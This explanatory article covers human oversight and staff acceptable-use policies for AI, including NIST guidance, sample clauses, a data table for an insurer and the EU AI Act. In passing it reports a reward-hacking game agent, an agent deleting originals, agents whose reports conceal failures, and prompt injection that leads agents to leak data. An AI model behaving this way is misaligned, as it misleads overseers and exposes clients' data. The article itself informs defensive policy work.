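# Human oversight and acceptable-use policies for AI inside organizations

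## What organizations guard against when staff work with AI

Human oversight of AI is the set of arrangements that let people monitor, check, stop or reverse what an AI system does. An acceptable-use policy is a set of written rules on what people may do with such a system. Organizations that let staff use AI can adopt both, along with technical limits built into the tools and tests of whether overseers notice when something goes wrong. The subject grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) available to any employee with a browser.

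In an ordinary case, an employee of an insurance broker has a forty-page client file and a call in ten minutes. She pastes the file into a free chatbot, asks for a summary of the client's cover, and forwards the answer to the client. The summary lists a $250,000 limit for flood damage, but the file contains no flood cover.

Two separate things have gone wrong here. The client's personal data has gone to a company with which the broker has no contract, and the client now believes something false about his insurance. A rule against pasting client files into outside tools, if the employee had kept it, would have prevented the leak. It would have done nothing about the flood limit, which could have turned up just as easily in a tool that the broker had bought and approved. (AI tools that staff use for work without the employer's approval go by the name of shadow AI.)

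The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the invented limit a confabulation in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). This document, known as the Generative AI Profile, is a companion to NIST's general AI framework. A language model writes by predicting the next word from patterns in its training data, so it can produce a plausible figure whether or not the file supports it. The output may also include made-up reasoning or citations, which NIST warns can lead people to trust it more.

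The employee's part in the error is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. NIST connects this bias to the technology's growing reliability, because people who have seen a tool get things right come to rely on it too much. The profile also covers the opposite problem, in which experts avoid a useful system out of needless distrust.

### Misuse, abuse, repurposing and misalignment

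In one sentence of the profile's appendix on governance, NIST puts four hazards side by side: misuse, abuse, "inappropriate repurpose" and "misalignment between systems and users". The sentence comes without definitions, and the agency left a glossary for later. In practice the four come apart roughly like this:

- Misuse is the use of an AI system for a purpose, or with data, that the rules or the law forbid. If the broker's rules barred client data from outside tools, the employee misused the chatbot the moment she pasted in the file, though she meant no harm.
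- Abuse is misuse with harm intended. A clerk who has a chatbot draft invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist is abusing it.
- Repurposing means taking a tool approved for one job and using it for another. A firm buys software to transcribe meetings, and a manager starts using it to rank staff for promotion on how they speak.
- Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does and what its user or organization intended. An employee asks an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps by itself, with tools such as files, email or payments) to clear the duplicates out of a client folder. It deletes the signed originals and keeps the copies.

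Distinguishing these risks matters because they get past different controls. A written rule helps with an employee who would have behaved differently had she known about it. It does little to deter the clerk, who is already breaking the criminal law, so access limits and records are more useful in that case. Repurposing tends to go unstopped because the tool is on the approved list, unless the employer approved a specific use along with the product. Misalignment can occur even when an employee follows every rule.

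Even NIST doesn't always use the same list. Its November 2026 bulletin on managing AI incidents, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), groups harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" and counts attacks on the AI systems themselves separately. "Malfunction" arguably describes the flood limit better than any of the four older terms.

### Three meanings of misalignment

Misalignment causes more confusion than the other terms, because different groups use it for things of very different size.

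NIST uses the term broadly. On a natural reading, a mismatch between system and user includes a misread request, a London office using a drafting tool built around American law, and an employee who mistakes a text predictor for a search engine. Depending on the mismatch, the remedy is a better system or a better-informed user.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the word more narrowly, for a system that pursues a goal nobody wanted. In a stock example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for its score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, and never finished the course, but the system outscored human players. A clearer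 request would not have helped, because training had instilled the wrong goal.

In practice, an employee who knows her client folder has a fair chance of noticing that the originals are gone, but she may have less evidence to go on when a system has an unwanted goal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to agents whose stated reasoning does not match what drove their actions, and to agents whose reports conceal failures. The NIST profile mostly does not cover these problems, because it deals with risks that already had evidence in 2024 and expressly sets aside speculative risks from more advanced systems.

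Misalignment has a third sense in the study of information systems in organizations. In *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 papers that were themselves reviews or research agendas. They found the same obstacles to adoption recurring: unreliable output, malicious misuse, the erosion of skills, and unsettled questions of privacy and accountability. They describe these obstacles together as a misalignment between fast-moving technology and organizations that are slow to adapt. This claim is about institutions, so it could hold even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

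The broad sense, which covers any gap between what the system did and what people intended, suits an employer best because a deleted contract does the same harm whatever happened inside the software. In this sense, the pursuit of an unwanted goal is the most serious case of the same problem.

### What NIST advises

NIST's generative AI profile covers organizational governance in about a page, Appendix A.1.2. NIST holds that people understand the risks and long-term performance of generative AI less well than those of other AI tools, and that they perceive and act on its output in widely varying ways. An organization's use of it may therefore warrant additional human review, more tracking and documentation, and greater management oversight. The appendix gives no threshold for when a use needs additional review, and no figure for how much output a reviewer should check.

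NIST also advises organizations to reuse what they already have. An organization can keep its risk tiers (classes of AI use that require the same level of oversight) or revise them for generative AI. It can also restrict applications that cause harm or exceed its stated risk tolerance. NIST lists 25 governance tools that carry over from other kinds of AI, including auditing, change-management controls, data retention, incident response, whistleblower protections and discouraging anonymous use. Most of these would be familiar to a compliance officer who has never used a chatbot. Our insurance broker presumably has a procedure for letters sent to the wrong client, and under this approach it would use the same procedure for the pasted file.

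NIST's appendix lists acceptable-use policies last, as "just one example" of adapting an existing protocol. It suggests them for formal human-AI teams, in which a person and a system share a task by design, and for other ways of dividing work between the two. NIST says such policies "can help to decrease" the four hazards, but the appendix offers no study to support this. Its themes came from consultations with a public working group, so the claim is best read as practitioners' considered opinion.

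In mid-2026, NIST's page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* listed no version of the profile later than that of July 2024. The page also carried a notice that NIST is revising the framework itself, which dates from January 2023. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST wrote the profile, but the guidance had always been voluntary and remained in place.

The uses that NIST lists in the appendix run from data labeling and code generation to summarization, search and chat, but the document's age shows in the absence of agents that move money or delete files. Such agents are central to a newer framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States. The framework is meant for examiners looking at how banks use AI. The OCC takes the same position as NIST on existing practice, which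 is that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. But it is more definite about the level of control, which should depend more on the consequences of a failure and how much the bank has delegated to the system than on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework is also guidance, and it creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

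That alert's title reflects a change in terminology. Since an executive order of autumn 2026, US federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", and the OCC explains in a footnote that the new term covers the same technologies. It does not refer to machines that surpass humans, which is what "superintelligence" usually means elsewhere. The switch is incomplete, since the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old name on NIST's topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

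### The people involved, and where they stand

Five parties appear in nearly every dispute about oversight. The supplier develops or sells the AI system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it in its own work. The employee operates the system, the overseer checks it or can stop it, and the person affected bears the consequences. In the broker's case, the person affected is the client, who had no say in any of it. The supplier and the deployer each write rules, and the two sets are easy to confuse. A staff policy is the deployer's acceptable-use policy for its employees, while a supplier usage policy sets out what the supplier's customers may not do with its system.

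The employee using an AI tool is often also the person overseeing it, even though the two roles are separate on paper. Mitchell and colleagues observe that chatbot companies tell users to check answers and that agents ask users for approval as they work, so the person who wants the job done quickly must also slow it down. They argue that suppliers and deployers should share this burden, which currently falls almost entirely on users. The division of responsibility is also unsettled at the official level. NIST's November bulletin lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

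People can oversee an AI system in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. For example, a chatbot drafts a letter to a client, but an employee must send it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a chatbot answers clients directly and a supervisor follows the conversations on a screen. Watching takes less time than approving every item, but it works only if the supervisor notices a problem in time and the action can be undone. It is therefore poorly suited to wire transfers, which are hard to reverse.

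Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues apply "in the loop" to anyone who takes an active part in a system's operation, including people who give feedback or label data. They trace the phrase to three sources: aviation, where the human is there to prevent accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes the consequential act; and machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. A manager who promises a human in the loop might mean any of these. The OCC's framework is itself a small example of the strict sense, as the agency says it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

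### Two older roots

Acceptable-use policies predate office AI by decades. They began with shared computer networks, whose owners needed to say what the capacity was for. The best-known early one governed NSFNET, the backbone network funded by the US National Science Foundation that linked American universities from the 1980s. It allowed research and education and barred most commercial traffic. Employers adopted the form in the 1990s, as office staff got email and the web, listing forbidden uses and warning that the company might read the traffic. Staff policies for AI inherit that form and its assumption that the danger lies in what the person does with the tool. But an AI tool can also make up content itself, a risk that email policies did not have to address.

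The other root is research on automation in factories, power plants and cockpits. The classic text is "Ironies of Automation" (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators mainly have to watch the system and take over when it fails, but people watch poorly when little happens and lose skills they no longer practice. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared when they have to take over.

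Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that long use of them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Their article is a position paper, and they call the evidence on agents "emerging". If they are right, adding human review, as NIST suggests, gives an organization less protection the longer it relies on that review.

### Four views and four questions

People who accept these points still disagree about what an organization should do first. Some would start with written rules, because staff need to know what is allowed before they can comply. Others want a named person to review the system's output and be accountable for it, which the EU's AI Act legally requires for some uses. Engineers and security staff often prefer to limit what the tool can do and keep records of what it did, because this relies less on people's memory or attention. Others think an organization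 shouldn't rely on any oversight until someone has tested it, for instance by placing known mistakes among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Do employees follow their employer's AI policies? Do human reviewers catch the errors that AI systems make? Can people supervise AI agents, which may take actions faster than anyone can read them? And who decides how an organization may use a system it has bought: the supplier, whose usage policy comes with the contract, or the organization itself, which has to answer to its clients?

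## The case for written rules: acceptable-use policies for staff

The case for starting with written rules is that individual employees mostly decide how an office uses AI, one request at a time. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 300 staff each send a chatbot ten requests a day. If a reviewer needed two minutes per answer, the firm would need more than eight full-time reviewers to read all 2,000 daily exchanges. No insurer of that size will hire them, so the employee using the chatbot makes most decisions about what to paste in and what to believe. A written rule costs little and can reach that employee before she decides.

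The other controls also need rules to work from. Someone has to decide that client files mustn't leave the firm before software can block them, and reviewers need to know which uses are forbidden. An employer will also struggle to discipline someone for doing something it never prohibited. Lowe (2026), an employment lawyer, argues in *AI is already in your workplace. Do you have a policy?* that without guidance, employees decide for themselves which tools are acceptable, what data to share and whether to verify an answer, and that some assume any tool they can open is approved. Lowe doesn't think rules are enough, because telling employees that they are "responsible" won't stop an unauthorized upload or correct a wrong answer. The firm also needs workable procedures, training and someone to keep the rules current.

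Some employees have had no guidance at all. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, held in October and November 2023. A public relations manager who feared that OpenAI would train on her campaigns had been pressing her company for rules and said, "we have no policy whatsoever." A content strategist had joined a firm where colleagues were already writing website copy with ChatGPT, and "there were no guidelines at all". Participants also described pressure to adopt the tools. The groups met to discuss the humanlike qualities of generative AI, and the researchers didn't count how many employers had rules, so the study is poor evidence of how common it is now to work without a policy. It does give good evidence of what that was like a year after ChatGPT's release.

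### The clauses of a staff policy

Published policies vary a good deal in length and tone, but the more comprehensive ones cover roughly the same topics, and each clause guards against a particular failure.

A policy should first define its scope, because people tend to exempt themselves. An employee may think the rules cover ChatGPT but not the assistant in her email program, or that they don't apply on her own phone. Lowe recommends covering AI built into browsers, office software and HR platforms, along with meeting assistants, agents, and personal accounts or devices that staff use for work. The Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Rust programming language, extends its *Internal AI Usage Policy* (2026) to contractors, interns and board members, but expressly excludes contributors to the Rust Project, which governs itself.

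The clause on approved tools and accounts keeps data from going to a company that has no contract with the employer. The City of Boston sorts tools into those that city staff built, outside products that the city has approved, and everything else. Any tool missing from the city's inventory counts as external, and staff "may not use External Tools for City work". Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* warns that approval of an enterprise service doesn't extend to the free or personal version of the same product. An employee who logs in to ChatGPT with a private account is therefore using an unapproved service, even if ChatGPT is on the approved list.

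Some data may not belong even in an approved tool. The *Administrative Staff Policy on Generative AI (GAI) Use* at Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences lets staff enter "level 3" data, such as contracts and performance reviews, into approved tools. It bars "level 4" data, which includes passport numbers, identifiable health information and passwords. The examples make the rule easier to follow, since few employees remember the levels but they can all recognize a passport number. The Rust Foundation's policy is less clear. One section bars staff from putting personal data into AI tools at all, while another forbids them to process it "without explicit permission", so an employee can't tell whether permission would make a difference.

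A list of forbidden uses deals with the case where the tool and the data are both fine and the purpose isn't. Employers disagree about where to draw this line, and hiring is a good example:

- Boston forbids staff to evaluate job candidates with generative AI, "including resume review".
- The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) let staff draft interview questions and screening materials with it, provided someone with deep expertise reviews the result.
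- Oxide, a computer company, accepts a language model as an aid in assessing applications, so long as a person still reads them.

A new employee could not guess which of these rules applies. Boston's is the easiest to follow, while Oxide's leaves the most room for a hurried manager to go from using AI for help to relying on it. Lowe would also limit each approval to exact tasks so that staff don't repurpose an approved tool. For example, permission to write marketing copy wouldn't extend to uploading medical records.

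The rule on checking before use is the one relevant to the broker's invented flood limit. Many policies only make the employee responsible for the output. San Francisco also tells staff, "Only work with content you know well so you can spot errors," and lets them use AI for code only if they know the programming language and can test the result. This guidance covers which tasks to use AI for as well as how carefully to read the output. It would have ruled out the broker's case, in which the employee had no time to read the file. Lowe would let staff check their own routine internal work but require fact-checking and a qualified person's approval for high-risk or external material.

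Disclosure protects readers who might otherwise assume that a person wrote, and so understood, what they are reading. Australia's Department of Finance requires it when AI content significantly influences a decision, could pass for human work, or has not been reviewed by a subject expert. Routine drafts that a staff member reviews and approves are exempt. Harvard FAS asks staff whether they would credit a colleague who had contributed as much, and whether a reader would feel deceived on finding out. Oxide doubts the value of disclosure because volunteering the use of a language model can distance an employee from responsibility for the content. The doubt seems fair, because employees can also use "the AI wrote it" as an excuse. The Australian exemption partly addresses this, since a named person has by then taken responsibility for the draft.

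A policy needs a way for staff to request new tools, because a closed list encourages workarounds. In Boston, employees email the technology department to describe the task and the tool they want to use, and its staff help them work out the risks. The Department of Finance keeps a register of approved uses that any team can consult.

Policies include reporting clauses because unreported mistakes will happen again. The same department gives staff separate contacts for security incidents and privacy breaches, and keeps an incident register for AI. The Rust Foundation tells staff to inform their line manager when an agent does something unintended. Its sanctions range from loss of access through performance management to dismissal "in the most serious cases". These sanctions conflict with the reporting clause. Staff read a policy without sanctions as advice, but an employee who expects to lose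 her job over an honest mistake will not report it. An employer can ease the conflict by promising leniency for prompt reports, but the foundation's policy does not promise this.

A policy needs a clause for exceptions because staff who meet an unworkable rule in an emergency will break it and may keep breaking it afterward. The software company GitLab's general acceptable-use policy is a useful model. It normally bars staff from keeping the most sensitive class of customer data on laptops, but support staff may copy it there for an open case if they log the work in the ticket and delete the data when the case closes. Any other exception needs approval from the security, legal and personnel departments.

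Finally, a policy needs an owner and a review date to keep it current. Boston publishes a log of each version of its policy and the officials responsible. It lists a first draft in May 2023, a complete revision in January 2025, and clarifications in March 2026. Review dates are rarer. Boston's log gives no date for the next revision, and the Rust Foundation promises only to review its policy "periodically".

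### A table for a 300-person insurer

An employee in a hurry won't read eleven clauses. She most often needs to know whether a particular document may go into a particular tool, and an employer can put the answers in a table. The table below is for an imaginary insurer with 300 staff. Anybody can open a public chatbot with a personal account. The licensed chatbot comes with a contract that forbids the supplier from training on the firm's data, and the firm manages the accounts. The agent can read and change files, send email and work in the claims system.

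| Data | Public chatbot | Company-licensed chatbot | Agent with system access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public:** brochures, published policy wordings | Yes. A leak would reveal nothing new, but staff check the text before it goes out. | Yes, with the same check, because the tool can still make things up. | It may draft, and a person publishes. Nobody can recall a wrong brochure from every client's inbox. |
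| **Internal:** procedures, staff schedules, unreleased prices | No. The supplier may keep the text or train on it. | Yes. The contract protects the data, and the firm controls the accounts. | It may read only the folders that the task needs. A person approves deletions, because the agent may misread the request. |
| **Client:** names, contracts, ordinary claims | No. The client's data would go to a company with no duty to the insurer. | Yes, for listed tasks such as summaries. Staff compare every figure with the file, because the tool may invent one. | Only for a registered use. A person approves each payment, message and change to a claim, because mistakes reach the client. |
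| **Restricted:** medical reports, passport scans, fraud files | No, without exception. A leak could do serious and permanent harm. | Only for named claims staff, after a privacy review. Few people need this, and errors here cost clients the most. | No. Hidden instructions in an incoming document could lead the agent to send the data elsewhere. |

The table has no row for passwords because staff may not enter them into any tool. Under the bottom row, a claims handler who wants a summary of a surgeon's report may use the licensed chatbot only if she is on the list; otherwise she has to read the report herself.

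Real employers disagree about the top left cell. Boston would say no, since it keeps external tools out of city work whatever the data. San Francisco strongly discourages public tools and makes staff get their department's approval first. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* permits them for routine official information, subject to each agency's policy, but tells staff to assume that anything they enter could become public. Under Boston's rule, employees don't have to classify documents under time pressure. The Australian rule allows useful work that endangers nobody and gives staff less reason to hide what they are doing. The Australian rule seems good enough for brochures, which the insurer gives away.

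It is hard to know which products belong in the middle column. San Francisco allows data up to level 4 in Microsoft's Copilot Chat but only up to level 3 in ChatGPT Enterprise. At the Department of Finance, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, the same Copilot license may handle sensitive and protected information for a registered use in "work mode", inside the department's own systems, but not in "web mode". Employees could not infer this from the product's name, so the insurer has to attach a list of products, accounts and settings to each column. Some data may be too sensitive for any AI tool. Harvard Medical School's *Guidance and tools for secure, ethical use of AI at HMS* approves none for its level 5 data.

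Agents need a different kind of rule, because they can do damage without leaking anything. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* compares using an agent to giving another person access to one's systems, and calls for human review before any action the AI suggests. The Rust Foundation has staff give agents only the tools the task requires, approve irreversible actions themselves, and treat outside text as untrusted, since malicious content in an email or web page can manipulate an agent that reads it. An organization that has approved a chatbot still needs rules for agents. SMU points out that agents, plugins and connectors may pass data to further services with different privacy practices, even when they run on an approved platform.

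### Fitting the rules to existing procedures

Most of these rules extend ones the insurer already has, as NIST recommends. GitLab, for instance, forbids staff to forward confidential business email to personal addresses. An employer with that rule can write most of its confidentiality clause by adding "or paste it into a personal AI account". It should probably also define "confidential" more carefully because, as Lowe notes, the details left in a document may still identify someone after the names are deleted.

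Records need more thought because AI tools create new ones. The City of San José tells staff that what they type into a generative AI system may be subject to a public records request. A private insurer doesn't face those requests, but it may have to hand over prompts in a lawsuit, so it needs to decide which ones to keep and for how long. Meeting assistants need particular care because they record people who may not have agreed to it. Boston requires informed consent from everyone present, even when the tool is the city's own. Harvard FAS has staff delete recordings, transcripts and summaries once they are no longer needed, in line with the university's retention rules.

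The insurer can add questions to its standard software procurement form about whether the supplier trains on customers' data, which features can act without approval, and what the supplier's own usage policy forbids. GitLab generally refuses requests for individually chosen software when it already has an enterprise product for the job, which keeps the list of approved tools short. Discipline needs the least new text. GitLab checks compliance through automated reports and audits, and the same disciplinary procedure, which can lead to dismissal, covers breaches involving chatbots and USB sticks.

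### What training adds

A table is of little use to staff who can't tell which row their document belongs in. Boston therefore requires staff to complete a course on generative AI in government before they can use the city's tools. At the Department of Finance, staff take a general course, practice writing prompts in a secure environment, and then talk to their manager about which tasks they must not do with AI and which uses the team has registered. Harvard FAS has no formal curriculum and points staff to campus events. The EU's AI Act also has a provision on AI literacy.

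The conversation with a manager fits the training to the job, and the focus groups give some reason to think this matters. Of the 35 remarks about abuse and fraud that Díaz and colleagues found in their transcripts, 27 came from the study's three policy workers. Communications staff talked mostly about factual errors. One described an AI suggestion for an article on cleaning a microwave's filter, which owners can only replace. An engineer had received a Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous to the system". People noticed the failures closest to their own work and could miss the rest. A technical writer acknowledged that engineers had raised problems "I wouldn't even think about watching for".

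Díaz and colleagues conclude that organizations should think about controls role by role. They inferred this from what people noticed and didn't test any training, but the inference is sensible. At the insurer, claims handlers could practice on summaries that contain an invented cover limit. Personnel staff could work through when summarizing applications turns into choosing among them. Anyone who runs an agent should know beforehand which of its actions the firm can undo.

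### The strict version

The strictest staff policy is a ban, which is attractive because nobody has to classify a document or check which account is open. Samsung Electronics adopted one in 2023. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) recounts Korean media reports from that April that one employee had given ChatGPT confidential source code while trying to fix a faulty database, and that another had shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written. On May 1 Samsung told staff to stop using such tools for work and warned that breaches of its security policies could lead to dismissal. It had reason to worry, because OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. Samsung soon described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translation and for summarizing documents.

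In June 2026, Samsung's Device eXperience division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its employees after a pilot with about 2,500 of them, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Samsung also planned detailed policies for different roles and a security framework. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) describes a wider rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to all Samsung employees in Korea and the division's staff worldwide.

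Samsung's two decisions are compatible, and the ban may have served well enough as a stopgap. In 2023 staff were putting source code into a public chatbot. In 2026 they got an enterprise product with data protection and managed accounts, which moved them from the first column of the insurer's table to the second.

Some employers treat a ban that way from the start. The City of Madison's *Interim Generative AI Policy* extended a six-month pause on generative AI in city business until March 31, 2026, while a team wrote guidelines. Departments could still apply for new uses through the city's usual technology request process. Lowe, a lawyer, thinks bans are impractical and often push employees to use AI without oversight. Bans also get harder to follow as suppliers build AI into ordinary software. The Australian Government warns its staff that generative AI is now built into search engines and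 office programs, where they may not notice that it is active.

### Do policies go stale?

The most common complaint about written rules is that the technology changes faster than anyone can revise them. In the focus groups of Díaz and colleagues, a policy worker who had helped develop her employer's internal rules on generative AI described "re-writing processes and changing things almost weekly". This is one person's account from 2023, but an engineer in the study described a related problem, in which a company writes guidelines for one version of a model and finds that they no longer apply when it switches to the next.

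Product names date quickly. Madison's policy, in force into 2026, gave Google Bard and Bing Chat as examples of generative AI, although Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat in 2023 and Google had renamed Bard in early 2024. The outdated names did little harm because the definition wasn't limited to them, but they would have caused more trouble in a list of permitted tools. Lowe would put the names in an appendix that the company can change without amending the policy, and Boston does much the same with its inventory.

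A more thorough reply is to tie the rules to things that change slowly. IDM reports that the Department of Finance decides which tool staff may use by the classification of the data, whatever the task. A medical report will be just as sensitive when the next model comes out. Rules based on consequences also last, because a requirement that a person approve every payment applies whichever agent prepared it. SMU still bans a few products by name, including DeepSeek and the transcription service Otter.ai, even for public data. The engineer's complaint also still partly holds, because advice about which tasks a model does well depends on that model's behavior, and someone has to retest the advice after each switch.

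Oxide relies least on fixed rules. The company thinks they are unlikely to work in a field that changes this fast, so it asks staff to reason from its values, with responsibility first. Its policy still contains some strict rules. Employees may not have a language model write their chat messages or emails, and public writing has to pass a program that detects AI text. Oxide can leave the rest to judgment partly because, by its own account, it hires people who write well. An insurer with 300 staff and ordinary turnover can't count on that much shared judgment and would probably be better off with the table.

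Rules based on data are hardest to apply to agents, because agents change what a tool can do with information the policy already allows it to see. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) replaced a document only 19 months old. The Canadian university widened the scope from generative AI to all AI, added guidance on agents, and linked the rules closely to its existing data classes. It expects to keep updating the list of permitted and unauthorized uses as new ones arise. The insurer could similarly review its main text once a year and its tool list whenever a product gains the ability to read, send or change something new.

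## The case for an accountable human reviewer

Lawmakers and professional bodies that put human review first think a decision affecting someone's rights, money or health needs a named person who understands it, can overrule the system, and answers for the result. If an employer requires a person to approve every payment, for example, these groups think appointing that person matters more than how the rule is worded.

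These requirements depend on each other. A case handler may learn by phone that an applicant lost her job last month, which won't show up in a benefits system that uses year-old tax data. This helps the applicant only if the handler is allowed to override the system's answer. Accountability gives the handler a reason to make the effort and the applicant someone to complain to.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of what can happen without an accountable human reviewer. From 2015, the government's welfare agency compared benefit records with tax records and averaged each person's yearly income over two-week periods. The average was often wrong for people with irregular work. Staff used to check these cases by hand, but the agency dropped most of the checking and left recipients to disprove the debts. By the time the government abandoned the method in 2019, the agency had unlawfully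 claimed money from more than 400,000 people. The software did simple arithmetic, and a more capable AI system might have made fewer mistakes, but the people affected by those mistakes would still have needed someone to hear their objections.

European law has tried for some time to guarantee that a human is involved in important decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts such decisions when an organization makes them "solely" by automated means. An organization may therefore be tempted to have an employee click "confirm" on whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this workaround harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The EU's newer rules on AI go further and apply whether or not an employee makes the final decision.

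### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides oversight between a system's supplier (the "provider") and its deployer. The supplier must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must find people to oversee it. Both duties cover only high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Lawmakers listed benefits because applicants typically depend on the money and are "in a vulnerable position" toward the authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*.

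Suppliers have to follow Article 14. They can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both, as long as the measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the wording as of July 27, 2026, the supplier must deliver the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

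- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies.
- Stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system advises people who then decide.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 is little use to a case handler who doesn't know whether it is a probability or a ranking.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

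Deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, must also have at least two competent people separately confirm a match before acting on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where two checks are deemed disproportionate, and a false match in those settings can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

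Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists other duties. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must inform employees before using a high-risk system on them at work, and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the supplier and the authorities.

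The article leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, so a reviewer assigned 200 files a day would have to argue that she lacks "the necessary support".

Article 4, on AI literacy, also deals with training and applies to every supplier and deployer, whatever the risk. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced this requirement in July. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", suited to employees' knowledge and to the people on whom they use the system, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The lawmakers explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every organization and burdened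 small firms in particular. An employer can probably comply by offering a sensible course, even if some staff learn little from it. However, Article 26 still requires the overseer of a high-risk system to be competent.

That stronger duty isn't in force yet. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems already on the market before those dates generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly, but the Act requires older systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030. For now, a European benefits office that wants accountable reviewers has to appoint them on its own initiative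 or under other laws.

The high-risk list also leaves out some decisions that matter a lot to the people they affect. In the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples, software that prices life insurance is high-risk, but software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid falls outside the insurance category. The insurer with 300 staff could therefore automate much of its claims work without triggering Article 14. It would still have good reason to appoint a reviewer, because a wrongly refused claim can leave a client unable to pay for surgery.

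### The American rule for federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that certain listed uses qualify, including decisions about federal benefits and hiring. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

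For each high-impact use, the agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment under conditions that reflect real use. If the supplier won't reveal the model, the agency can query it and study the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
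3. Monitor the system for declining performance and harm.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, on that particular system.
5. Provide human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, and use it.

The fifth practice gives an agency little guidance because it calls only for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". According to a footnote, approval in advance is sometimes impossible, since an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve the action. The agency must then work out some other form of oversight and accountability.

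An agency that can't comply has to "safely discontinue" the use, with two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, the people involved can opt out. The chief AI officer can also waive a required practice after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertifies it every year, and the agency publishes a summary with the justification.

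Much of this continues a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the two and finds that impact assessments, training and additional human oversight survived. The newer text drops the right to opt out of some AI decisions and a requirement to notify the public in plain language. Appeals now matter more because an applicant can no longer expect to ask for a human at the start.

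### What the agencies reported

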